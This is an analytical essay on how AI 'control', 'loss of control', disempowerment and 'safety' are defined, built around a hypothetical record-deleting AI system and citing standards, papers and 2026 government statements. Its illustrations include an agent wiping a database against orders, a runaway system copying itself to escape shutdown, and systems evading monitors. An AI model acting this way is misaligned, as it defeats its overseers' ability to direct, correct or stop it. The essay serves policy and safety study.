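The definition excludes goals that are impossible, such as travelling faster than light, and goals that nobody can achieve reliably, such as winning the lottery without cheating. It also excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sun. What counts as plausible and reliable depends on the context, and Chin and colleagues leave that judgment to those who set the goals.

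Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals the entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them the system. An entity can be a person, a company, a country or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. The entity and the system can overlap. In the Apollo programme, for example, the United States set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and up to 400,000 of its people worked to achieve it. An AI can be part of the system, or an entity itself if its behaviour is sufficiently directed at goals. Classifying it as an entity doesn't require judging whether it is conscious.

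They give four requirements for being in control. The right-hand column applies these to S's maker, assuming the maker's goal is to serve its customers without losing any of their records.

| Requirement | What it involves | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing goals, and replacing those that fail | Managers can do this as long as the company could still manage without S |
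| A control loop | Sensing, deciding and intervening, over and over | Weak, since staff see only 2 percent of S's actions before they take effect |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Staff can halt S but can't restore records |
| Aligned goals | The goals of the parts contribute to those of the whole | An instruction to save storage space may conflict with keeping records |

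The requirements can conflict. Giving part of a system more freedom usually lets it deal with more problems, but also lets it depart further from the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one place brings less in another. Suppose S takes 10,000 actions a day and its one reviewer can check 200, which is the 2 percent in the company's file. If the reviewer had to approve every action in advance, S could take only 200 a day. The company would control each action but could no longer serve its customers, so it would lose control of the goal the actions were meant to achieve.

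Control in this sense is relative to a goal. In the company's trial, 997 of 1,000 customers kept all their records. The company reliably achieved its goal of preserving records if "reliably" means 99 percent of the time, but not if it means 99.9 percent. Control is also relative to an entity, because the three customers who lost records had no control over the loss, even if the company was satisfied with the overall result.

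Some theorists deny that anyone controls complex social systems. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a political or economic system, and should try to become attuned to it instead of commanding it, by observing how it works and shaping the conditions under which it operates. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call indirect control. For example, a delivery company doesn't steer its drivers' trucks, but it can offer a bonus for punctual deliveries. If we bar the word "control", as Chalmers suggests, the two sides seem to agree on most of what an outsider can do, which makes much of their dispute verbal.

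### Control of AI or control of outcomes?

Most definitions of losing control to AI describe an AI that escapes or undermines human oversight. Chin and colleagues are more interested in whether people can still get what they care about, such as food, friendships and working institutions. They give the example of a farmer who goes hungry after a great harvest because he can't cook.

Either kind of control can exist without the other. S halts whenever staff tell it to, yet it destroyed records that its customers wanted to keep. Chin and colleagues give a larger-scale example, in which courts are swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Each AI system may have done what its user wanted, and none has gained control of anything, but the courts may no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts. Conversely, a company with good backups can preserve its records even if it can't direct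 its AI system in detail.

This change of focus covers harms that a definition based on escape would exclude, and these harms don't require superintelligence. It also gives people more ways to respond. For example, a court can require better proof of where evidence came from, even if no one can restrain the AI systems that produce fakes.

But the broader definition doesn't separate losses caused by AI from other losses, and a regulator who wants to address the risks of AI needs to know which are which. A business that fails because of a drought or a cheaper competitor has also lost the ability to achieve its goals. The broader definition can also be much harder to test. Staff can test in an afternoon whether S halts, but finding out whether a society still achieves its goals requires a list of the goals and perhaps years of observation, by which time it may be too late to halt anything.

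A more serious problem is that people can remain in control under this definition by wanting less. Suppose AI systems run the economy and the government, and people gradually stop wanting any say in either. They set themselves modest goals, such as tending a garden or learning the piano, and achieve them reliably. Chin and colleagues could answer that these people have lost the ability to set larger goals. That is a good answer if "ability" covers goals people could have set but didn't. But if the AI systems make larger goals unattainable, those goals are no longer plausible, and the definition requires only the ability to set plausible goals.

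If the AI systems also grant people's larger wishes but could stop at any time, whether people are in control depends on what "reliably" means. They are in control if it means only that they have got what they wanted so far, but not if it means that they would still get it after the systems' aims changed. An analysis of AI risk needs the second meaning, because a change in the systems' aims is one of the dangers it is supposed to assess. In that sense, people control outcomes only if they have some control of the AI systems or can manage without them.

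Anyone defining control for a risk analysis should therefore report both kinds. For S, the drills measure one and the lost records the other.

### The ISO/IEC standard and meaningful human control

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. The specification defines an AI system as controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. The older engineering concept of controllability requires that inputs can take a system from any state to any other. By Bridgman's rule the two concepts should have different names. S is controllable in the ISO/IEC sense because staff can halt it, though they can't bring it to every state they might want.

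The specification deals with whether an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from the system to the operator, and what this transfer costs. If S takes 10,000 actions a day and staff need ten minutes to notice a problem and take over, S will take about 70 actions in that time. Those actions could do a great deal of damage even if the button staff use to intervene works perfectly. The external agent can also be a second AI system. S is controllable in this sense if the second system can intervene in it, but this leaves open who controls the second system.

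Being able to intervene doesn't ensure that anyone intervenes for good reasons or takes responsibility for the result. The term "meaningful human control" is meant to include both. Campaigners and diplomats popularized it in debates about autonomous weapons, where they worried that a person might do no more than press a button when a machine told them to. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed two conditions for such control.

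The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. If a customer needs a record for a court case, that is a reason not to delete it. S satisfies the condition in this case if it would keep the record for that reason, and fails it if it would delete the record regardless.

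The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one designer or operator who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. S's reviewer checks 200 actions a day. If the reviewer approves them without understanding their consequences, and nobody else in the company understands them either, the condition fails even though a human approved each one.

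Neither condition requires a person to direct the system from moment to moment. A self-driving car might meet both while its passenger sleeps, and might fail both if the person holding the steering wheel can't understand its warnings. Meaningful human control is therefore a better standard than the ability to intervene for deciding whom to hold responsible. But an inspector can count successful attempts to halt a system much more easily than check whether it responds to moral reasons, and people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. Tracing also doesn't prevent harm by itself, since someone can be clearly responsible for a disaster that the system still causes.

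Under these definitions, the company's evidence supports different conclusions about S:

| Definition | Is S under control? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC controllability | Yes, on the evidence of the drills |
| Engineering controllability, with the records as part of the state | No, because nobody can restore them |
| Chin and colleagues | Depends on the goal, whose goal it is and how reliably they must achieve it |
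| Meaningful human control | Unknown, because the file has nothing about S's response to reasons or who understands its effects |

### Is control over an AI always good?

Most of these discussions assume that more control is better. In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) finds this assumption in Bostrom's and Russell's writing about AI and questions it. Some forms of control, such as self-control, are good, perhaps even in themselves, but control over other people is often wrong, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm therefore asks when it is good to control an AI, especially a robot that looks and behaves like a human.

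If an AI were a person in the moral sense, complete control over it would be hard to justify. If it only resembled a person, controlling it might still be objectionable because of what it represents. But controlling a person is sometimes acceptable, as when a parent holds a child back from a busy road. Chin and colleagues report that Vacek (2023), replying to Nyholm, considers limited but substantial control over AI desirable. They also think their own definition avoids the problem, since people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. This works only if the AI systems leave people enough power to keep that control.

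Nyholm's question is a good reason to keep approval out of the definition of control. If control meant *beneficial* influence, we could not ask whether some control over AI is bad. The question also arises for a system like S, which nobody is likely to mistake for a person. To check each of S's actions before it takes effect, the company would have to read all of its customers' correspondence. This would give the company control over S, but also more power over its customers.

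## Deciding when control has been lost

During its trial, S destroyed the records of three customers, although staff could halt it whenever they tried. Whether the company had lost control of S at that point depends on the definition. Some require only that a system did something its operator had not allowed. Others require that nobody can get control back, that the damage is enormous, or that people can no longer steer their own society.

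The definition of loss of control has legal effects. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of advanced AI should report. They found no ready-made definition in older industries. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

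### Losing control of a system

In a 2025 RAND report on preparing for loss-of-control emergencies, Somani and colleagues defined loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix and colleagues quote this definition. A single failure of oversight involving one system can meet it, but whether it does depends largely on how severe the consequences could be. An agent that ignores its instructions for an hour might meet the definition if it runs a power grid, but not if it files invoices.

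The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition of lost control. Its 2025 edition described systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as ASIS International summarises it, also describes systems beyond anyone's control, but says that regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Suppose people could stop a system only by switching off a country's data centres for a week. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this system because there is a clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 wording seems to include it because that path is expensive. The word "anyone's" also excludes a stolen system that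 the thieves now direct, even though its owner has lost control of it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the danger as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues take this to mean that losing any one of these abilities is enough. On that reading, control is already being lost today. They give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. But the code can also be read as requiring the loss of all three abilities, just as saying that someone has lost the ability to walk or talk usually means they can do neither. On this second reading, S is not a case of lost control, because staff can still shut it down.

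US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill with a broader definition. It lists several kinds of behaviour, any one of which is apparently enough, and only the last item mentions harm to humanity. The first is an AI system acting contrary to its instructions or programming, which would include a chatbot that answers in French when the user asked for German.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers the most exact definition. An agent's operator has lost control if, at some time *t*, three conditions hold:

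- *a*ₜ ∉ *A*(*s*ₜ): the agent's action *a*ₜ is not among those that the operator authorised for the situation *s*ₜ.
- Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≠ ∅: the action changes something observable outside the agent.
- No safeguard interrupts the change.

The company has lost control if S deletes a record it had orders to keep, but not if S only considers deleting it, or tries to and the file system blocks the attempt. An examiner can decide this from the logs without guessing what S intended. The weakness of this definition is that operators can avoid a finding of lost control by authorising more. If the company permits S to do whatever it likes with customers' files, S counts as under control no matter how many it destroys.

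Companies' safety frameworks mostly deal with the stage before control is lost. Chin and colleagues describe Meta's 2026 framework, which focuses on how the company could fail to understand or oversee its systems. It lists capabilities that could lead to this, such as doing AI research without help, noticing tests and monitors, and behaving differently when monitored. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers models with the potential to "undermine human control". Both frameworks address what a model could do, which a company needs to know before releasing it, but neither gives a rule for deciding whether a particular incident was a loss of control.

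### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control comes in degrees. They rate an event by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Harm can be easy to interrupt even if its effects can't be undone. The damage S did has low persistence because staff could stop S from destroying more, even though the three customers will never get their records back.

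| Degree | What happens | Lower boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain | None |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | About 1.4 billion dollars in damage |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

To arrive at these degrees, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and 4 of those ended in human extinction. They used the damage to measure both severity and persistence, on a logarithmic scale where 1 dollar scores 0 and 550 trillion dollars scores 100. A loss of *d* dollars therefore scores

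100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, 50,000 dollars scores 32 and 1.4 billion dollars scores 62.

The boundary of 1.4 billion dollars comes from a 2011 US government assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it cost at least 1 billion dollars (about 1.4 billion after inflation). For attacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was 100 million. An AI system that did 500 million dollars of damage to a power station would therefore be classed as a Deviation, although a cyberattack that did the same damage would have been a national-level event under the 2011 assessment. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries are meant to be exact.

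A bigger problem is that severity and persistence are both based on the same damage estimate, so all 12 scenarios lie on a single line in the graph. This may be good enough for the scenarios in the literature, since disasters that last longer usually cost more. But the graph can't represent a blackout that costs 10 billion dollars and ends within the hour, or a system that nobody can stop but that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

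It is also unclear whether a Deviation counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues call it one of three degrees of loss of control, but leave "loss of control" out of its name. They worry that "crying wolf" over minor events will lead people to ignore serious ones, so a separate name for minor events makes sense. A law that used their scheme would still have to specify whether developers must report Deviations.

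### Losing control without an escape

People can also lose control by no longer using it. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the 2025 International AI Safety Report described both an "active" route to loss of control and a "passive" one, in which humans stop exercising appropriate oversight.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole societies. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. For example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee, although nobody is in charge of the thousands of workers who produce and deliver it. People influence such systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't function without human work. Even brutal governments have needed workers, so they could not neglect everyone's basic needs for ever.

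If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, and the companies can use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Humans could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any AI system escaping or plotting against anyone, even if each system does exactly what its owner wants.

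Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people now direct 90 percent of an economy worth 100, and later direct 20 percent of one worth 1,000. Their resources have risen from 90 to 200, but they have lost most of their influence over what the economy does. This is relative disempowerment. If the prices of food, land and energy have meanwhile risen fivefold, people can afford less than half of what they could before. If that leaves them short of necessities, it is absolute disempowerment. (The figures are illustrations.)

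*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable because AI needs power stations, chip factories and courts that enforce contracts. If AI eroded the institutions behind them, its own progress might slow, and people might have more time to respond. This possibility is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it does not affect the definition.

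Bales (2024), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describes three ways in which AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. An AI that polices a city and punishes disobedience dominates its people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's power to get desirable things. An AI that buys up farmland until nobody else can afford food incapacitates people without giving orders. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. If they made every important decision well, people might live comfortably and still be disenfranchised.

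Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people have been losing control to AI for some time. Because they define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, people can lose it without any AI gaining it. Besides courts swamped with fake evidence, their examples include research journals swamped with fake submissions and an AI system that wrongly flagged Dutch benefits applicants for fraud. They also cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy, so that the airline lost a little control over its own prices.

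### Does the wider sense cover too much?

The objection to saying that a court has lost control when it can't cope with fake evidence is that "loss of control" would then cover any technology with bad effects, and would no longer identify anything that people fear about AI in particular. By the same reasoning, the court presumably also lost control when photocopiers first let lawyers overwhelm it with paper, and cars brought a loss of control because they caused traffic jams.

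Narrower definitions can have the same problem. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect losses of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who said the term covers a "very wide spectrum". The study notes that even a chatbot getting around one of its restrictions is technically a loss-of-control event.

Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Suppose a court clerk can no longer tell whether an exhibit is genuine. The court may still reach reliable verdicts by other means, and if those fail too, parliament can change the rules of evidence. On this view, a jammed road and the disempowerment of humanity are both losses of control, though they differ vastly in scale. A report that "control was lost" should therefore state who lost it and at what level.

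This is a good answer to the complaint that the term treats small problems and disasters alike, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the term fails to pick out AI, because photocopiers can also cause losses at several levels. Anyone who uses the broad definition for AI policy needs to add that an AI system contributed substantially to the loss. It would also help to call this kind of loss "disempowerment" and keep "loss of control" for AI systems that people can't direct or stop. The two call for different remedies, since better off-switches would not have helped the court.

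### Three cases

The definitions can be compared on three invented cases:

- **The agent.** An AI agent has permission to read a company's invoices. It starts changing them and sends 50,000 dollars to the wrong suppliers. Staff stop it within an hour and get the money back.
- **The court.** People submit so much AI-generated evidence that a court can no longer tell which exhibits are genuine. Every AI system involved did what its user asked.
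- **The runaway.** A research system has copied itself, without permission, to computers in many countries. It ignores its makers and nobody can shut it down, but it hasn't harmed anyone so far.

| Definition | Agent | Court | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary* | Lost | Not lost | Lost |
| EU code of practice | Lost, if losing one ability is enough | Not lost | Lost |
| Somani and colleagues | Not lost, because little was at stake | Not lost | Lost, if it could cause a catastrophe |
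| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Not lost | Not lost | Lost |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Outside their scheme | Unclear, since persistence is high and severity low |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not lost | Possibly a step towards disempowerment | Not lost by this alone |
| Bales | Not lost | Incapacitation, if a small scale is enough | Not lost yet |
| Chin and colleagues | Lost by the company, for an hour | Lost by the court | Lost by its makers; for others it depends on their goals |

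The verdicts on the agent differ mainly over recovery. *The Missing Boundary* counts an unauthorised change as a loss of control even if someone reverses it later, while the International AI Safety Report counts only systems that people would struggle to bring back under control. The verdicts on the court depend on whether control means control of AI systems or of what happens to people. The verdicts on the runaway differ mostly over harm. In the accounts based on disempowerment, loss of control depends on what people can no longer do, and so far the runaway has taken little from anyone except its makers.

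The table omits the company frameworks because they don't classify incidents. They would have been most useful for the runaway, though, because tests for the ability to evade monitoring might have given a warning before it copied itself.

### What each definition would mean for incident reports

Suppose a law requires companies to report every loss of control. S takes 10,000 actions a day, or 3.65 million a year. If one in 100,000 is unauthorised and takes effect, the company would file about 36 reports a year under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*. Five hundred such companies would file about 18,000. If an agency could investigate 200 of these reports and chose them at random, it would miss almost 99 percent of the serious ones.

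Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the same companies would file nothing until a system was beyond anyone's control. The agency could easily read every report, but by the time each one arrived, it would be very difficult or impossible to do anything about the system. The definition is suitable for describing the disaster that reporting is supposed to prevent, but not for deciding when companies must report.

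The degrees proposed by Stix and colleagues could help the agency decide which reports to read first. But assigning a degree requires an estimate of the damage, which may take months, and the agency would read about the runaway last because it hasn't done any damage yet. A better reporting form would have separate entries for what the system did, whether it had permission, how long people needed to stop it, what damage it did, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The agency could then apply whichever definition it needed, and change the definition later without losing its old data.

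The form should also cover failed attempts. *The Missing Boundary* excludes actions that a safeguard blocks, which is reasonable for counting actual losses. But ten blocked attempts by S to copy itself to another company's computers would be stronger evidence of future danger than one misdirected payment.

The court would not appear in any of these reports. No developer's logs would contain an error, because every system obeyed its user. The court itself would have to notice the problem and report it to a body that can change the rules of evidence, which an AI regulator usually can't do.

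### Did humanity ever have control?

Some people reject the fear of losing control to AI on the grounds that we never had control, since nobody planned the industrial revolution or chose the shape of the world economy. Chin and colleagues attribute this view to Lee (2021).

The objection doesn't work for individual systems. Staff can halt S today, and if they can't next year, they will have lost an ability they demonstrably had. The objection is much stronger when the subject is "humanity". Humanity has no government and seldom sets itself a goal, so it is hard to say what it controlled before any loss. Saying that "humanity will lose control of its future" can suggest that everyone now has a say in that future, which most people have never had.

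But people can lose influence without ever having had full control. Voters who once got their way on 4 out of 10 important issues, and later on none, have lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to have been in charge. They think societies have served people fairly well because they depended on people's work, and that AI could end this dependence. Someone who accepts Lee's point can still worry about that. A writer can avoid the objection by replacing "humanity" with particular people and naming the influence they might lose, such as workers' power to strike.

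### Official promises of human control

In late November 2026, several governments spoke of keeping AI under human control. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on November 30 for nations to accept the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, with four guardrails:

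- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

So far this commits Britain to putting the subject on the agenda, but it doesn't commit any other country or any company to anything. Burnham has also asked AI companies to be transparent. The guardrails are more informative than the principle, because the first guardrail divides control into alignment, monitoring and the ability to intervene. It still doesn't define "we". The agent example meets the requirement that people can intervene, since staff noticed the problem and stopped it, but not the requirement that the system does what people want. The runaway example meets neither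 requirement. The court example might fall under the last guardrail, if people who fake evidence count as bad actors.

The word "retain" is also optimistic. In a letter dated the day before, the government's AI Security Institute told Burnham that no known method ensures that "an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If control means that people can reliably direct a model, as one reading of the EU's code requires, developers can't retain it because they don't yet have it. They can retain the ability to switch a model off, and a compact that promised this would be easier to check. OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence describes people remaining in control "of the future", which is a much larger promise than control of AI systems.

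The American and Chinese accounts of the November 19 summit in Shenzhen differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

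These are three different rules. A drone that chose by itself to destroy a single truck would break the first, but probably not the other two. If an officer approved a large attack and AI then chose every target, the attack would comply with the third but might break the first. None specifies what the human must know or be able to refuse, so an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds may count as "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

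Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This covers all AI, not just weapons, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's own appeal rather than an agreement between the two leaders. The article doesn't mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed superintelligence, without defining it.

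An earlier agreement may depend more directly on definitions. According to the White House's account, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Suppose one government reports every unauthorised action that has an outside effect, while the other reports only systems that nobody can bring back under control. The first will send many messages and get few or none in return, and may conclude that the other is hiding its accidents.

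## Specifying what "safe" means

Staff could halt S in every drill, but it still destroyed three customers' records. Human control therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although governments promise to keep AI under human control largely because they expect this to prevent harm. "Safe" needs its own definition, which has to specify which harms count, how much risk of them is acceptable, and how certain anyone has to be about the size of that risk.

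### Freedom from intolerable risk

The usual engineering definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The earlier definition in ISO/IEC (1990), "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", means almost the same thing, because the 2014 guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

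Under this definition, a safe product can still hurt someone. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and advises writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". If S's maker followed this advice, it would replace "safe to deploy" with something like "S cannot delete a record that has no backup", which a customer could check.

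Whether S is safe in this sense depends partly on whether a customer's records are property. If only physical property counts, S did no harm in its trial. If records count, three customers in 1,000 suffered harm within six months, and someone has to decide whether that risk is tolerable. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A restaurant might tolerate this risk for its old menus, but a hospital would not tolerate it for patients' files, so S could be safe for the restaurant and unsafe for the hospital.

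The guide also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the maker of an AI system can't blame a customer for a careless instruction if such carelessness is predictable. It calls for a review of the tolerable level of risk when technology improves. Once backups cost almost nothing, people may stop tolerating a risk of data loss that they used to accept, and S would no longer be safe even though it hadn't changed.

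This definition has a problem because people accept risks in return for benefits. A patient may accept an operation with a 20 percent chance of death because the disease is certain to be fatal. The risk is acceptable, but few people would call the operation safe. Under this definition, S's maker could also make S safe just by making it more useful, even if customers lost as many records as before. Analysts can avoid this problem by reporting the risk and the benefit separately before judging whether the risk is tolerable.

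### Low risk and low uncertainty

In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) objected to defining safety as the inverse of risk, because every risk figure is an estimate and some estimates are based on much better knowledge than others. Möller, Hansson and Peterson developed this view in 2006. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied it to AI in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* and defined safety as minimising both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it, which is uncertainty that more knowledge could in principle remove.

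Suppose one system fails 50 times in 100,000 tests and another fails once in 2,000 tests. Both have an estimated failure rate of 0.05 percent. But with 95 percent confidence, the first system's true rate is below about 0.06 percent, while the second's could be as high as 0.24 percent. The two are equally safe if safety means only low estimated risk, but the first is safer if safety also includes low uncertainty.

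Uncertainty is greatest where there is no data. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that when a case is unlike any in a model's training data, the model's answer depends entirely on assumptions built into it. Even if S had handled thousands of English invoices without a mistake, we would know little about how it would handle a Japanese one.

Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), argues that we need this broader concept to make sense of ordinary engineering, where several safety principles do more than reduce calculated risk. For example, engineers often add another barrier even when they calculate that nobody will ever need it. But an engineer can express doubts about a calculation as a probability. Suppose the calculation puts the chance of failure at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of failure is 1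 in 10. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, so an extra barrier reduces risk in the ordinary sense.

This reply works when someone can quantify the uncertainty. For a new kind of AI system, that may not be possible, and the uncertainty then has to appear separately in the report. The thesis also concludes that people who reject a technology that experts rate as low-risk may be reacting reasonably to how little the experts know.

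### Staying within a desired set of states

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define a system as safe if it stays within a desired set of states. Their definition does not mention probability, and they look for guarantees that hold in the worst case, even against an ideal adversary.

This is a very strict standard for anything that runs for a long time, because S can satisfy the definition forever only if its chance of leaving the desired set is exactly zero. If S has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the set in any month, it has an 11 percent chance of leaving it at least once in ten years (1 − 0.999^120).

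The verdict also depends on who chooses the desired set. S has already left the set if it contains only states in which every customer's records are intact, but not if the company accepts losing the records of up to five customers in 1,000. Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic if the system can never return to the desired set, so their definition depends on whether a harm is reversible, regardless of how bad it is. Nobody can restore the three customers' records, so under the stricter set their loss was a catastrophe, and so would be the permanent loss of a single unimportant email.

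This definition works best for a component whose behaviour engineers can prove, such as a storage program that they can show never deletes the last copy of a file. Almost any whole service with thousands of customers would count as unsafe under it.

### AI safety as a field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a field of research. In their view, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two narrower conceptions. One restricts the field to catastrophes caused by future systems, and the other to work that uses safety engineering methods.

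They judge a conception by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common, and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. They think the catastrophic conception fails the first test because most technical work is on existing models and applies to small and large harms alike. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. The engineering conception leaves out both philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power and proposals for licensing large models.

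Critics say the broad conception covers too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes both and describes how the term has broadened from safety science's main concerns, which were harm to health, property and the environment. It now also covers new kinds of harm, such as unjust institutions and existential risk, and milder ones, such as low mood after talking to a chatbot.

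Classifying existential risk as a new kind of harm is open to question. Killing everyone is the most extreme form of the harm that safety engineers have always tried to prevent, so mainly the scale and mechanism are new. The loss of human agency without any deaths is a better example of a new kind of harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer Tasioulas that their conception leaves out questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to help people flourish. These exclusions limit the field only weakly, since almost anyone who dislikes an effect of AI can describe it as a harm.

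A more practical worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, but would still get it if it reduced harm more than other work. They suspect it would not reduce harm more. This reply depends on funders being able to compare very different projects. Suppose one project will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another will reduce a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion deaths by a tenth. The second saves 10,000 lives on average, but its funders will very likely never see a result. If funders reward visible results, they will choose the first. Someone who thinks funders make this mistake has a reason to want a separate field for catastrophes, even if they agree that all harms matter.

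Both sides also fear that companies will misuse the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a developer can talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules about present harms. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite concern, that when safety is mixed up with other good properties, a company can present a model that is only more capable as a safer one. People in the field also disagree about who belongs to it. *Alignment and safety part one* describes AI ethicists who mistake safety researchers for accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible), and accelerationists who mistake them for ethicists.

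The dispute matters more for certification than for research, because a research field can be broad without much loss when each researcher works on only part of it. Suppose a regulator certifies S as "safe" only if it passes tests for 40 different harms, from data loss to low mood, and each test wrongly fails a good system 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a good system has an 87 percent chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.95^40). The regulator would have to reject nearly everything or loosen the tests until passing them meant little. It would do better to certify S against named harms. Fearnley and Habli hope that wider use of the word will push developers towards this by making them say which harms they mean.

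### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose S's maker repairs the fault that destroyed the records, runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no harmful failure. Let *p* be the probability that S fails harmfully in a single use. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5 percent:

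(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 tests, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If S failed once in 1,000 uses or more often, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests would be at most 5 percent.

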